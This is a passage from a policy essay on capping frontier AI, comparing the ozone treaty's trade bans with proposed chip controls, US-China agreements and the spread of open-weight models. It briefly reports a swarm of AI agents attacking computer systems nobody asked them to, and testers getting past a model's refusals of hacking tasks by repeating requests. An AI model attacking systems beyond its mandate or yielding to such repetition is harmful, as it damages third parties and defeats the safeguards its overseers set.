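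Self-interest is a convincing explanation for why the first parties joined, since they were mostly rich and would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. It explains much less about South Korea, which had a growing CFC industry to protect, or about India and China, which would not join until they were promised money. The trade bans seem to have mattered most for countries like South Korea, after the largest consumers had already joined out of self-interest.

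### Smuggling and secret production

The trade bans worked against states that openly stayed out but were much less useful against illegal trade. By 1997, smugglers were moving an estimated 20,000 tons of the chemicals a year. Owners of old refrigerators and air conditioners in rich countries still wanted CFCs, and developing countries could still make them legally. Trade in recycled CFCs was legal, so smugglers relabeled new CFCs as recycled. The parties responded by requiring every country to license imports and exports.

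When Russia missed its deadlines in 1996, the parties recommended financial help. Victor reports that the one threat to cut off a country's support from the fund, made against Mauritania for failing to report data, got almost immediate results. A party that persistently broke the rules could in principle lose its trading rights, but Lundberg and colleagues found that the parties had never suspended anyone as of 2022.

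The most serious known breach came to light in 2018. Scientists measuring the atmosphere reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam, had risen by about 13,000 tons, or 25 percent, after 2012, even though countries were reporting almost no production. In 2019 Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tons a year of new emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise, and the source of the rest remained unclear.

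China inspected foam factories and closed illegal production sites, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. Outside measurement had exposed the breach, and the Chinese government could stop it without the other parties having to punish anyone. But the breach had gone on for more than five years before scientists reported it. The bans on trade with non-parties did not apply because China was a party.

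### Which parts carry over to AI

An AI cap could copy Article 4 by restricting either the chips developers need for training or the trained models themselves. The comparison with CFCs fits chips in some important respects but hardly fits models at all.

| Feature of the ozone case | AI chips | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Only near a high ceiling |
| A controlled good that crosses borders | Mostly | No |
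| An adequate substitute | No | No |
| Detection from outside | Only for large sites | No |
| Harm that builds slowly | Not for loss of control | Not for loss of control |
| A product that nobody can copy cheaply | Yes | No |

Chip production, mostly in Taiwan, is even more concentrated than CFC production was. A few suppliers could therefore deny chips to a holdout without waiting for most of the world to join. The ozone treaty lacked this advantage because many countries could make their own CFCs. The advantage would last only until the holdout built its own chip industry, as South Korea was starting to do with CFCs. The number of actors able to produce models above the cap depends on how high the parties set it.

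Under a trade ban, customs officers could stop chips from entering a non-party state, but a developer there could still rent chips in another country over the internet. Chips also last for years, whereas a leaking refrigerator needs more CFCs, so a holdout that had stocked up before the ban could keep training models. Better algorithms would let it do more with the same chips each year.

Models are even harder to stop at a border. A non-party can sell access to one online or send the weights as a file. Parties could block known services, but they would struggle to identify software or designs made with a forbidden model. The proposed ban on electronics cleaned with CFCs failed for the same reason, since a finished product may carry no trace of how it was made.

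Models below the ceiling could substitute for stronger ones in much of the work people want done, and chipmakers could still sell chips for permitted uses. But a refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, while a weaker model doesn't give a government the military advantage it hoped for from a stronger one. The Multilateral Fund could pay a factory for new equipment. It's much harder to decide how much to pay a government for giving up a possible lead in AI, and a government that expected a decisive lead might not accept any amount.

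CFCs mix through the atmosphere, so scientists could measure the total amount without entering factories. AI has no equivalent signal. Satellites can spot the buildings and power supplies of very large data centers, but they can't detect what the chips inside are computing. They may miss smaller clusters, and a stolen or secretly trained model leaves nothing to measure from a distance.

**Speed of harm.** The extra CFC-11 released over six years came to about 78,000 tons, or 7 percent of what the countries and blocs on the OECD's list consumed in 1986. The damage was small enough that the parties could find the breach late and still recover. The treaty could also start with modest cuts and wait years for more members. An AI cap might be able to start as slowly if the harm were job losses, but it might not if the harm were loss of control, because one uncapped system could do irreversible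 harm before the parties noticed it.

Someone who smuggles a ton of CFCs has one ton to sell, and must smuggle more to supply the same customers next year. Chips are similar, since owning one doesn't help anyone make another. But someone who steals an AI model can copy it for almost nothing, and so can everyone who receives a copy. A trade ban that stopped 99 percent of attempts to move a model abroad could fail completely if one copy got through.

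Restrictions modeled on Article 4 therefore make more sense for chips than for models, and they would have to begin before a dangerous model existed. They would work best against a small or medium-sized state that depends on imported chips. If the United States or China stayed out, the parties might not be the larger market, and other countries could turn to the holdout instead for chips, models and trade.

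## What proposed AI agreements do about outsiders

The ozone treaty's trade bans denied outsiders trade that they could regain by joining. Most proposals for AI agreements also deny outsiders something, usually chips, but not all of them promise to restore access when an outsider joins. A lack of chips will slow a developer whatever its government has signed, but the government has a reason to sign only if signing restores access.

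### A coalition led by the United States and China

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, proposed a draft treaty that the United States and China would join first before drawing in nearly everyone else. Its limit of 10^24 FLOP would stay in place until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intended), which could take decades. The coalition would eventually need almost every country because a state that is no threat to the cap today might be one in ten years.

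Scher and colleagues expect most governments to sign once they understand the danger. Members would get benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If these benefits didn't persuade some states to join, the coalition could impose economic sanctions on them.

The coalition would first impose export controls on a state that stayed out, covering AI chips and what the state would need to manufacture them, and would try to stop smuggling. If the state still worked toward superintelligence, the members would turn to diplomatic pressure, visa bans and sanctions. After that, they could disrupt the work by any other means they had. Scher and colleagues compare this last step with past interventions against states that broke arms-control agreements.

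The design is strongest if China joins. Outsiders could then not get chips from China, and the coalition would need only a few more members, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, to control nearly all advanced chipmaking. Under those conditions, export controls on a small state might hold for a long time.

The draft's measures would do much less about a member that quit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that because the draft lets members keep their chips in monitored facilities, a member that left could begin a forbidden training run almost immediately. They think a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild if the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories, but they left the chips in place so that people could keep using existing AI. They also say that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and suggest starting with transparency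 and confidence-building measures.

### Plan A and a pause at the level of experts

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a pause at the level of top human experts, also depends on a deal between the United States and China. Few outsiders could reach a cap that high at first, so the two countries would have more time to bring others into the deal.

A high ceiling would also give the parties more to offer outsiders. A coalition limited to 10^24 FLOP would have little to sell that outsiders couldn't already download. Under Plan A, the parties could sell expert-level services in medicine, engineering or administration, and many governments might be happy to buy those instead of building their own systems.

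The drawback is that an outsider would also have better research to build on. The plan advises against releasing frontier weights, but it would have governments open their AI research to one another. This should make the main parties less suspicious, though methods that many governments know are hard to keep from other governments. An outsider that learned them would mainly need chips, so the parties would probably have to control chips for as long as the pause lasted.

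### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for the industry to slow down for two reasons. Amodei had become convinced that AI was beginning to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

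The plan has three steps, which don't have to happen in order:

- Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access to its work, similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support where the law restricts such coordination.
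- The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. It outlines legislation that would make frontier companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. The wait would limit the speed of development without setting a fixed ceiling on capability. It resembles the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms wait for safety research to catch up.

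A law of that kind would deal with American companies that refused to slow down voluntarily. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht says that almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer defected from the industry's consensus. Leicht also points out that the consensus was incomplete and that the Trump administration might be able to use antitrust law to block it.

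Amodei would negotiate with China while restricting its access to AI hardware. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), his September essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and called for a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside China. These measures are meant to protect the American lead. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, or those projects could pull ahead.

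The November essay says the United States should pursue coordination with China without loosening export controls. China would then face the same controls whether or not it slowed down. The controls might still keep China below a dangerous level of AI capability for longer, but they would give it no reason to join an agreement.

### What companies and governments have agreed to

None of these three plans is in force, but the leading companies did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The name is misleading because President Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

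Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor the models' abilities and alignment. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that the monitoring works, and a committee of independent board members should oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord sets no ceiling and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

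The accord has no penalty for staying out. Amazon, which also trains its own models, is not among the six signatories, and neither is any Chinese developer. The terms were presumably easy to accept because they don't stop anyone from building anything. The outside auditors could still be useful later, since a cap would need people already familiar with the leading companies.

A few days before the accord, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Amodei describes it as an incident reporting hotline and cites the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) as the announcement. A hotline may help two governments deal with an accident before either mistakes it for an attack, but it doesn't restrict what they build.

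The two governments had already discussed keeping the strongest models from malicious non-state actors. In *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Lawder (2026) reported in May that they would set up a protocol of best practices for this. They can agree on this while still competing on AI, because neither would benefit if a terrorist group obtained a frontier model.

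| | First members | What it limits | What outsiders face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | United States and China | Training compute and some research | Chip controls, sanctions, then disruption; benefits for joining |
| Plan A | United States and China | Capability, at the level of top experts | No access to frontier weights |
| Amodei's steps | Companies, then democracies | Speed of progress | Law for domestic companies; chip controls and talks for China |
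| White House accord | Six companies | Nothing; it calls for controls and audits | Nothing |

### Denying chips and chipmaking equipment

Chip controls slow developers down. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that bans on shipments of advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. A vice-president of Tencent's cloud business made a similar complaint in 2025. CSIS also reports Liang's estimate that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results.

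That handicap is real but not enormous. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, better methods would make up for a twofold disadvantage in about eight months and a fourfold one in about fifteen. The comparison is rough, because the leaders improve their methods too. But if the leaders had stopped at a ceiling, a handicap of that size would only delay an outsider's approach to it.

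Tighter controls might work better than the existing ones. In *Back to the Future*, Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, finds that the existing controls have had patchy results but considers it too early to call them a failure, partly because Washington was slow to close loopholes.

If the coalition restricted chip exports, its chipmakers would lose customers, and Nvidia has much more to lose from such controls than the AI developers whose competitors the controls hold back. An outsider can also retaliate. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that China wants the most advanced American technology in exchange for licenses for critical minerals, rare earths and magnets. China had already used this leverage. *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (White House, 2025) describes a deal in which China agreed to effectively eliminate its export controls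 on rare earths and end its retaliation against American chip companies. The United States, for its part, suspended for one year a rule that extended its own export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted firms.

Barrett argued that parties to the ozone agreement would enforce its trade ban because open trade would leave them worse off. Governments in an AI coalition might reason the same way if they feared that a rival would use AI chips for military purposes. Companies that sell the chips would not reason this way, and neither would an allied country that sold chipmaking equipment and didn't share the fear.

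Denying chips to an outsider may also speed up its own chip production. Asia Times reports a consensus in China that more curbs will only push Chinese firms to advance. This is plausible because a Chinese developer that can buy Nvidia's chips may prefer them to those of Huawei, China's leading designer, and a ban sends those customers to Huawei. But Chhabra argues that China intends to make all the advanced technologies itself anyway, and that any deal would last only until it could. If so, the controls speed up China's program less than critics suppose, because Beijing would pay for much of it anyway.

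Controls on chipmaking equipment seem better suited to a long-lasting cap than controls on chips alone. A chip ban creates a protected market for Chinese suppliers, while an equipment ban limits how much they can sell there. An equipment ban would still encourage China to develop its own machines, but that would probably take longer than designing chips.

All of this would change if China joined the coalition, because few of the remaining outsiders could retaliate as painfully or build their own chip industry. If China stays out, it could supply other holdouts. According to Asia Times, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Those countries wouldn't necessarily follow China in staying out of a cap, but they would have another source of AI.

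### Trading the controls for a pact

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of "throttling" to secure a mutual deal. The natural way would be to tighten restrictions on chips, equipment and remote access while China raced, and relax them if it slowed down.

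The twenty-actor example shows why the condition matters. An actor with b = 1 and c = 3.5 loses 2.5 by joining. Suppose it also loses 4 without access to foreign chips. If joining restores that access, the actor gains 1.5 overall by joining. If the controls stay in place whether or not it joins, it loses the 4 either way and is still 2.5 better off outside.

Permanent controls could indirectly make holdouts easier to persuade, because an actor short of chips gives up less by promising not to pass a ceiling it can't reach soon. If the controls cut c from 3.5 to 2, joining would leave the actor worse off by only 1. It would still stay out without an inducement, but a smaller one would be enough.

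The United States has already used part of the threat of throttling, because it restricts chip sales to China. It could still tighten the rules or offer to lift some of them. But if allies and companies think the United States might soon trade the restrictions away, a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker may resist giving up Chinese customers, and chip companies may keep their Chinese contacts in the hope that sales will resume.

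The parties also can't easily take back chips they have delivered. A chip lasts for years, so China could slow down, collect the chips and then speed up again. Delivering them in installments would reduce the temptation, particularly if the chips went to facilities that the parties could monitor, as the draft by Scher and colleagues requires. The coalition could also keep its controls on chipmaking equipment, so that China stayed dependent on further deliveries. China would understand this, and might prefer its own chips even if they were worse.

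### Offering access

A coalition can also reward those who join. CNAS (2025), another Washington research institute, recommends giving other countries access to valuable AI applications to reduce their demand for frontier computing power of their own. The recommendation is meant to make the United States the preferred AI partner and doesn't include a cap. The same policy would also suit a cap, because a government that can rent good AI has less reason to train its own.

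Selling outsiders access to members' AI models should cost the coalition little, since customers would pay for most of it. It would also be fairly safe if the models ran on members' own servers, because the seller could cut off a customer that broke the cap, which it couldn't do with chips it had already shipped. Some capabilities would still leak, because a customer could use a model's answers to train its own.

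Access to subsidized AI services would appeal most to countries that want AI for hospitals, tax collection and schools. It wouldn't satisfy a government that wanted AI for its armed forces and feared that the supplier would turn it off in a crisis. Such a government might take the services and keep building its own models.

### A climate club for AI

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would adopt a common minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions. To make staying out expensive, they would also put a small tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon went into the goods. In Nordhaus's simulations of fifteen regions, tariffs of a few percent sustained wide participation at a modest carbon price, but at a very high carbon price even a 10 percent tariff did not bring every region in.

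Unlike a trade ban, a tariff can profit the countries that impose it. They collect revenue and may push down the price of their imports, whereas a country that refuses to sell chips loses the sale.

In the ozone example, two actors each lost 0.25 when trade between them stopped, and joining became worthwhile only after fifteen others had joined. If a tariff instead makes an outsider lose 0.25 to each member, and each member gains 0.1 from each outsider, joining becomes worthwhile once five others have joined. At that point, an actor gets 6 − 3.5 + 1.4 = 3.9 as a member and 5 − 1.25 = 3.75 as an outsider.

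This result holds only if outsiders don't retaliate. If they impose the same tariff in return, both sides lose 0.15 for each member-outsider pair, and a country doesn't gain from joining until eighteen others have joined. A club facing small countries might not need to worry about retaliation, but one that included the United States and not China certainly would, given what happened with rare earths.

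A country that adopts a modest carbon price gives up a small part of its income, so a tariff of a few percent is a penalty of roughly the right size. A government that thinks a lead in AI will decide the next war, or make its economy several times larger, won't give up that lead to avoid a small tariff. A club would work better on states for which the cap is only a moderate sacrifice, which is probably most of them.

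### Would a cap keep China in second place?

Goldstein and Salib's objection is serious, but it applies to some kinds of limit more than others. If everyone moved at half speed, a Chinese developer that is three months behind would need six months to reach today's American level. The Americans would have moved on by then, so it would never catch up. A ceiling above current models lets the follower catch up, because the leader stops at the ceiling while the follower keeps advancing.

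| Limit | What happens to the American lead | Who has most reason to object |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies slow down and China does not | It shrinks | The United States |
| Everyone slows down equally | It stays | China |
| Ceiling below current models, which stay in use | It mostly stays | China |
| Ceiling well above current models | It disappears as followers arrive | The United States |

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) raises the American objection that a slowdown would help China. This objection would be strong against an open-ended slowdown by democracies alone. Amodei replies that democracies should slow down only by as much as they are ahead, but they would need to know the size of their lead and keep checking it.

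The third row resembles the draft by Scher and colleagues. They say their agreement would give up the American technological lead, but it would let American companies keep running their existing models while forbidding others to train equally large ones. The ban on new research would help preserve that difference. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask to train a few models to the level the Americans had already reached.

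The ozone treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to make their cuts. An AI agreement could similarly let followers catch up to the leaders' level before the cap applied to them. This would answer the complaint that a cap locks followers into second place, but the leading country would have to wait while its main rival caught up. Even if both had equally capable models, the country with more chips would have an advantage because it could run more copies. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centers as China, although sources differ in what they count as one. The United States might therefore give up less of its lead than it seems, which could make a catch-up period less satisfying to China.

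American officials draw a different conclusion from the gap. Lawder reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead. He may be right about the talks, since a government that is behind has good reason to discuss limits on its rival. But it has less reason to sign a treaty that would keep it behind. In the contest that Roussel and colleagues modeled, the weaker state was also harder to persuade.

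A large American lead could also provoke China. A 2025 FP Analytics report, cited by Bauschard, warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. That is a reason not to use chip denial simply to make the lead as large as possible, especially since most of the coalition's own AI chips come from Taiwan.

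China's public response has been hostile so far. Stan reports that Beijing dismissed Amodei's plan as a Cold War script, and its foreign ministry called the warnings "fearmongering". Scott Singer, in the discussion with Leicht, attributes the hostility partly to fierce opposition to American containment. He thinks Beijing's position could change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The reaction came right after an essay proposing that Washington cut off China's supply of chips, so it is weak evidence of how China would respond to an offer that included chips.

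### Whether a slowdown serves the leading companies

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the AI industry should regulate itself. Karpf notes that when Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did two months later. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would use regulation to protect themselves.

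It is reasonable to suspect that leading companies favor limits out of self-interest, but how reasonable depends on the rules. A ceiling restrains the leaders first and lets smaller companies catch up, so a leading company would have little selfish reason to favor one. A common speed limit suits a leader better because every company keeps its place. Audits and resident evaluators also cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than they cost a new one, so investors in new companies have reason to worry.

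Exempting small developers from the full set of requirements until they came near the frontier would address some of this, although the exemption would have to shrink as dangerous models became cheaper to train. It also matters who writes the standards. Under the White House accord, the six signatories meet to set them, so companies that don't exist yet have no say.

Amodei's record somewhat supports the claim of good faith. Anthropic accepted outside evaluators before any law required it to, and Amodei says the company has given up revenue and parts of its lead several times. But a sincere proposal can still help the company that makes it. This one would be easier to trust if the details came from a government that also listened to smaller developers.

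### States that have no frontier developer

Most countries have no AI company near the frontier, and these plans all give their governments little say. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the governing council starts with just the United States and China. The two could add states with significant power or special leverage over AI, such as those that make chips or chipmaking equipment. A good argument for a small council is that it can change the rules quickly when the technology changes, since a compute limit could be badly out of date within three years.

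But a state without a seat would have to accept a ceiling that two foreign governments could raise whenever they chose. It might fear that they would stop everyone else and later resume development together. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made two promises to states without nuclear weapons in return for their restraint: access to peaceful nuclear technology, and negotiations by the nuclear powers toward disarmament. Many of those states have complained ever since that the nuclear powers did not keep the second promise. An AI agreement that offered only access to infrastructure would have no equivalent to the disarmament promise.

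Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an earlier reply to Amodei, argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, governance must extend beyond a single coalition. It recommends a UN General Assembly process on how to verify frontier AI. The states most exposed to biological attacks and cyberattacks would have a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting. A body with wider legitimacy than any coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

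A UN process would be slow, and the General Assembly can't force the United States or China to stop a training run. The leading powers could give other states a real say without giving each one a veto. For example, they could require a certain number of states outside the council to agree before anyone raised the cap, but let the council lower it quickly in an emergency. Countries with no frontier developer would lose little by accepting the cap, and a say in raising it would give them some protection against the two governments that could gain the most by abandoning it.

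## Open-weight models and how fast outsiders approach the ceiling

Most of these proposals try to control what outsiders can buy, but a developer that can't get chips or paid services can still download an open-weight model for free. How much this weakens a cap depends on how far the best open-weight models are below the ceiling and how quickly they are approaching it.

### What a release changes

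In June 2026 a US order restricted access to two of Anthropic's models by nationality. The Next Web calls it the first export control on specific AI models rather than chips. Anthropic had no practical way to apply the rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. A developer that has released a model's weights can't switch it off everywhere, because other people have copies on their own machines.

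Releasing a model's weights also removes most safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that monitoring users, filtering requests and banning accounts all require control over access. A developer can still train a model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but someone with the weights can often train the refusals away. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals of hacking tasks without any retraining, by repeating the request a few times.

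The people who download a model haven't agreed to any cap, and the developer usually doesn't know who they are. They still need chips to run it. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. That is more than the 1,280 gigabytes of memory in 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored. But a smaller model can be more dangerous. In October Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, first among open-weight models for cyber skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion parameters, which would fit on three H100s at the same compression.

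### Releases below, near and above the ceiling

Releasing an open-weight model well below the ceiling breaks no rule. It may help the cap, since people who can get a good model for free have less reason to want a forbidden one. But it also gives every developer a model at that level. A holdout that starts from the download skips the original training run, so it needs its own chips only for the further training required to reach the ceiling.

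A model released just below the ceiling may later exceed it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of the improvement to further training of the same base model. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploiting security flaws, and Z.ai admits that the model's cyber ability developed faster than expected. Because GLM-5.2's weights were already public, another capable team could have tried something similar, though without Z.ai's data and compute. Better tools can also raise a model's abilities without changing its weights, for instance by letting it run programs, check the results and try again.

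The parties could allow for this by setting a lower ceiling for releasing a model than for building one. The gap between the two ceilings would have to cover any improvements others could make after release, which are hard to estimate. Testers would need to try training the model in the dangerous skill before approving its release. AISI made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' full abilities, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate them.

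Releasing the weights of a model above the ceiling does much more damage than building one in private, because everyone with enough chips can then use it. The parties could punish the developer, but they couldn't get the weights back. If a single actor can cause the harm that the cap was meant to prevent, the cap has failed at that level of capability. The parties would also be forgoing a model that all their rivals now had for free, so they would probably raise the ceiling or abandon it.

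### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding how long ago the best closed model was as good as today's best open-weight model. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score.

For its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI plotted the best open and closed scores over time and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines, which is the time by which open models lagged. An open model counted as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower. For the May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI repeated the comparison for each day since January. It re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher at least 5 percent of the time. The average gap in scores was 7 points in the first study (90 percent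 interval 0 to 14) and 8 points in the second (7 to 11).

The American government's testing institute, CAISI (2026), and its British counterpart, AISI, instead looked for the closed model that best matched a particular open one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long open models took to match the first strong AI agents.

| Source | Date | Skill | Lag |
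|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1–5.3), reported as about 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Agent tasks | 4.8–6 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

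The estimates vary partly because they define catching up differently. Epoch's estimate would be six months instead of four if the open model had to have the higher score. The rise in Epoch's estimate from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the interval around the three-month estimate includes four months and Epoch changed its method.

The choice of tests matters even more. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind the frontier on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, and those behind the frontier seem to do this more. But testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse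 than it is.

Kimi K3's estimated lag behind the US frontier depends heavily on the index used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 put the model about a month and a half behind on an index dominated by agent tasks and short coding problems. On a preliminary version of Epoch's index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

After a closed model makes a jump in ability, the lag also grows by a month each month until an open-weight model matches it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. This may partly explain why Epoch's October figure for cyber skills is higher than most of the July ones, though the tests also differed. AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the trend in cyber skills isn't clear.

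Cloutier and colleagues argue that the time open models need to catch up has halved with each era of language models. Open models took about eight and a half months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and then five to six months, in two comparisons, to match the first strong agents. Neither drop is a full halving, and the tests were hand-picked separately for each era, so the trend may not continue. But the newest general figure is Raschka's, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the frontier in December, and it suggests that the gap hasn't widened much.

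These figures probably understate how far open models lag behind the best models, because leading companies use their models privately before releasing them. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, 114 days passed before it released the related model Fable 5. An open model four months behind Fable 5 would then be nearly eight months behind what Anthropic had privately. Adding the full 114 days may overstate the gap, since open-weight developers also hold models back for a while.

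Outsiders can have secret models too, so the lag of open-weight models isn't the lag of every holdout. For example, a state that trained a model only for its army would not appear in any of these measurements.

A cap also depends on how long followers will take to reach today's frontier. This can differ from the time since the leaders passed the followers' current level. Scaling01 estimated in July that Chinese models would need about eleven months from April to match Mythos Preview, or just under nine if Moonshot stayed on its own trend. Raschka's ranking would mean that Moonshot beat this forecast, at least on that index. Scaling01 assumed for both figures that the leaders would keep advancing, whereas under a cap they would stop.

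### How outsiders catch up

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how developers with so much less compute can stay so close to the leading ones.

Outsiders can copy published methods, or work out unpublished ones from what the leaders reveal. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several developers followed within months, some of them using several times less compute. But a copier still has to run experiments and then a training run that might take three months. By then the leaders have moved on, and they can copy everyone else's methods too.

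Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, whether they are leaving a leading company or joining one. The leading American companies can usually pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch doubts that copying and staff movement together could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

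Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, probably helps followers more. Epoch roughly estimates that it lets a developer reach a given level of capability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. It also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, were enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Distillation works less well when the model being trained is very small. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent.

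Released weights save a follower even more work because they give it the finished model. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that Moonshot published a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure along with the weights. Another developer could use K3 and also learn how Moonshot built it. Downloading weights only takes a follower as far as the best open-weight model, so it would need distillation or its own research to get closer to the frontier.

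A thief who stole a leader's private weights would have no such limit and could close the whole gap at once. It is hard to estimate how much theft has helped outsiders catch up so far, because a successful thief would have good reason to keep it secret.

None of these channels lets a follower surpass the developer it learns from, so a holdout would need to do its own research to exceed the ceiling while the leaders obey it.

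### The dispute over distillation

In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei argued that distillation lets China build much better models than its chips would normally allow, and that it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the United States, though not level with it. Epoch's estimate fits this fairly well. If the chip controls force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much compute, as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said, a several-fold saving from distillation could offset most of that disadvantage.

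Others think distillation gets too much credit. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* attributes much of China's lead in open models to good researchers, substantial compute and strong models of its own. Sequoia thinks distillation mainly shortens the expensive last step from a strong model to one near the frontier.

Distillation is also difficult to prove. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak hacking results. One possible reason is that the American models refuse many hacking requests, so their outputs contain few examples to learn from. If so, a leader's safeguards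 also slow the spread of dangerous skills, at least until followers train for those skills themselves, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. Developers often distill their own models, or other models with permission, and Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, asks governments to deal with unlawful copying without restricting distillation in general. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's complaint hard to understand, given that its industry has been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. That is a fair point about property, but it has little bearing on a cap, which has to deal with the spread of dangerous abilities whoever owns the data.

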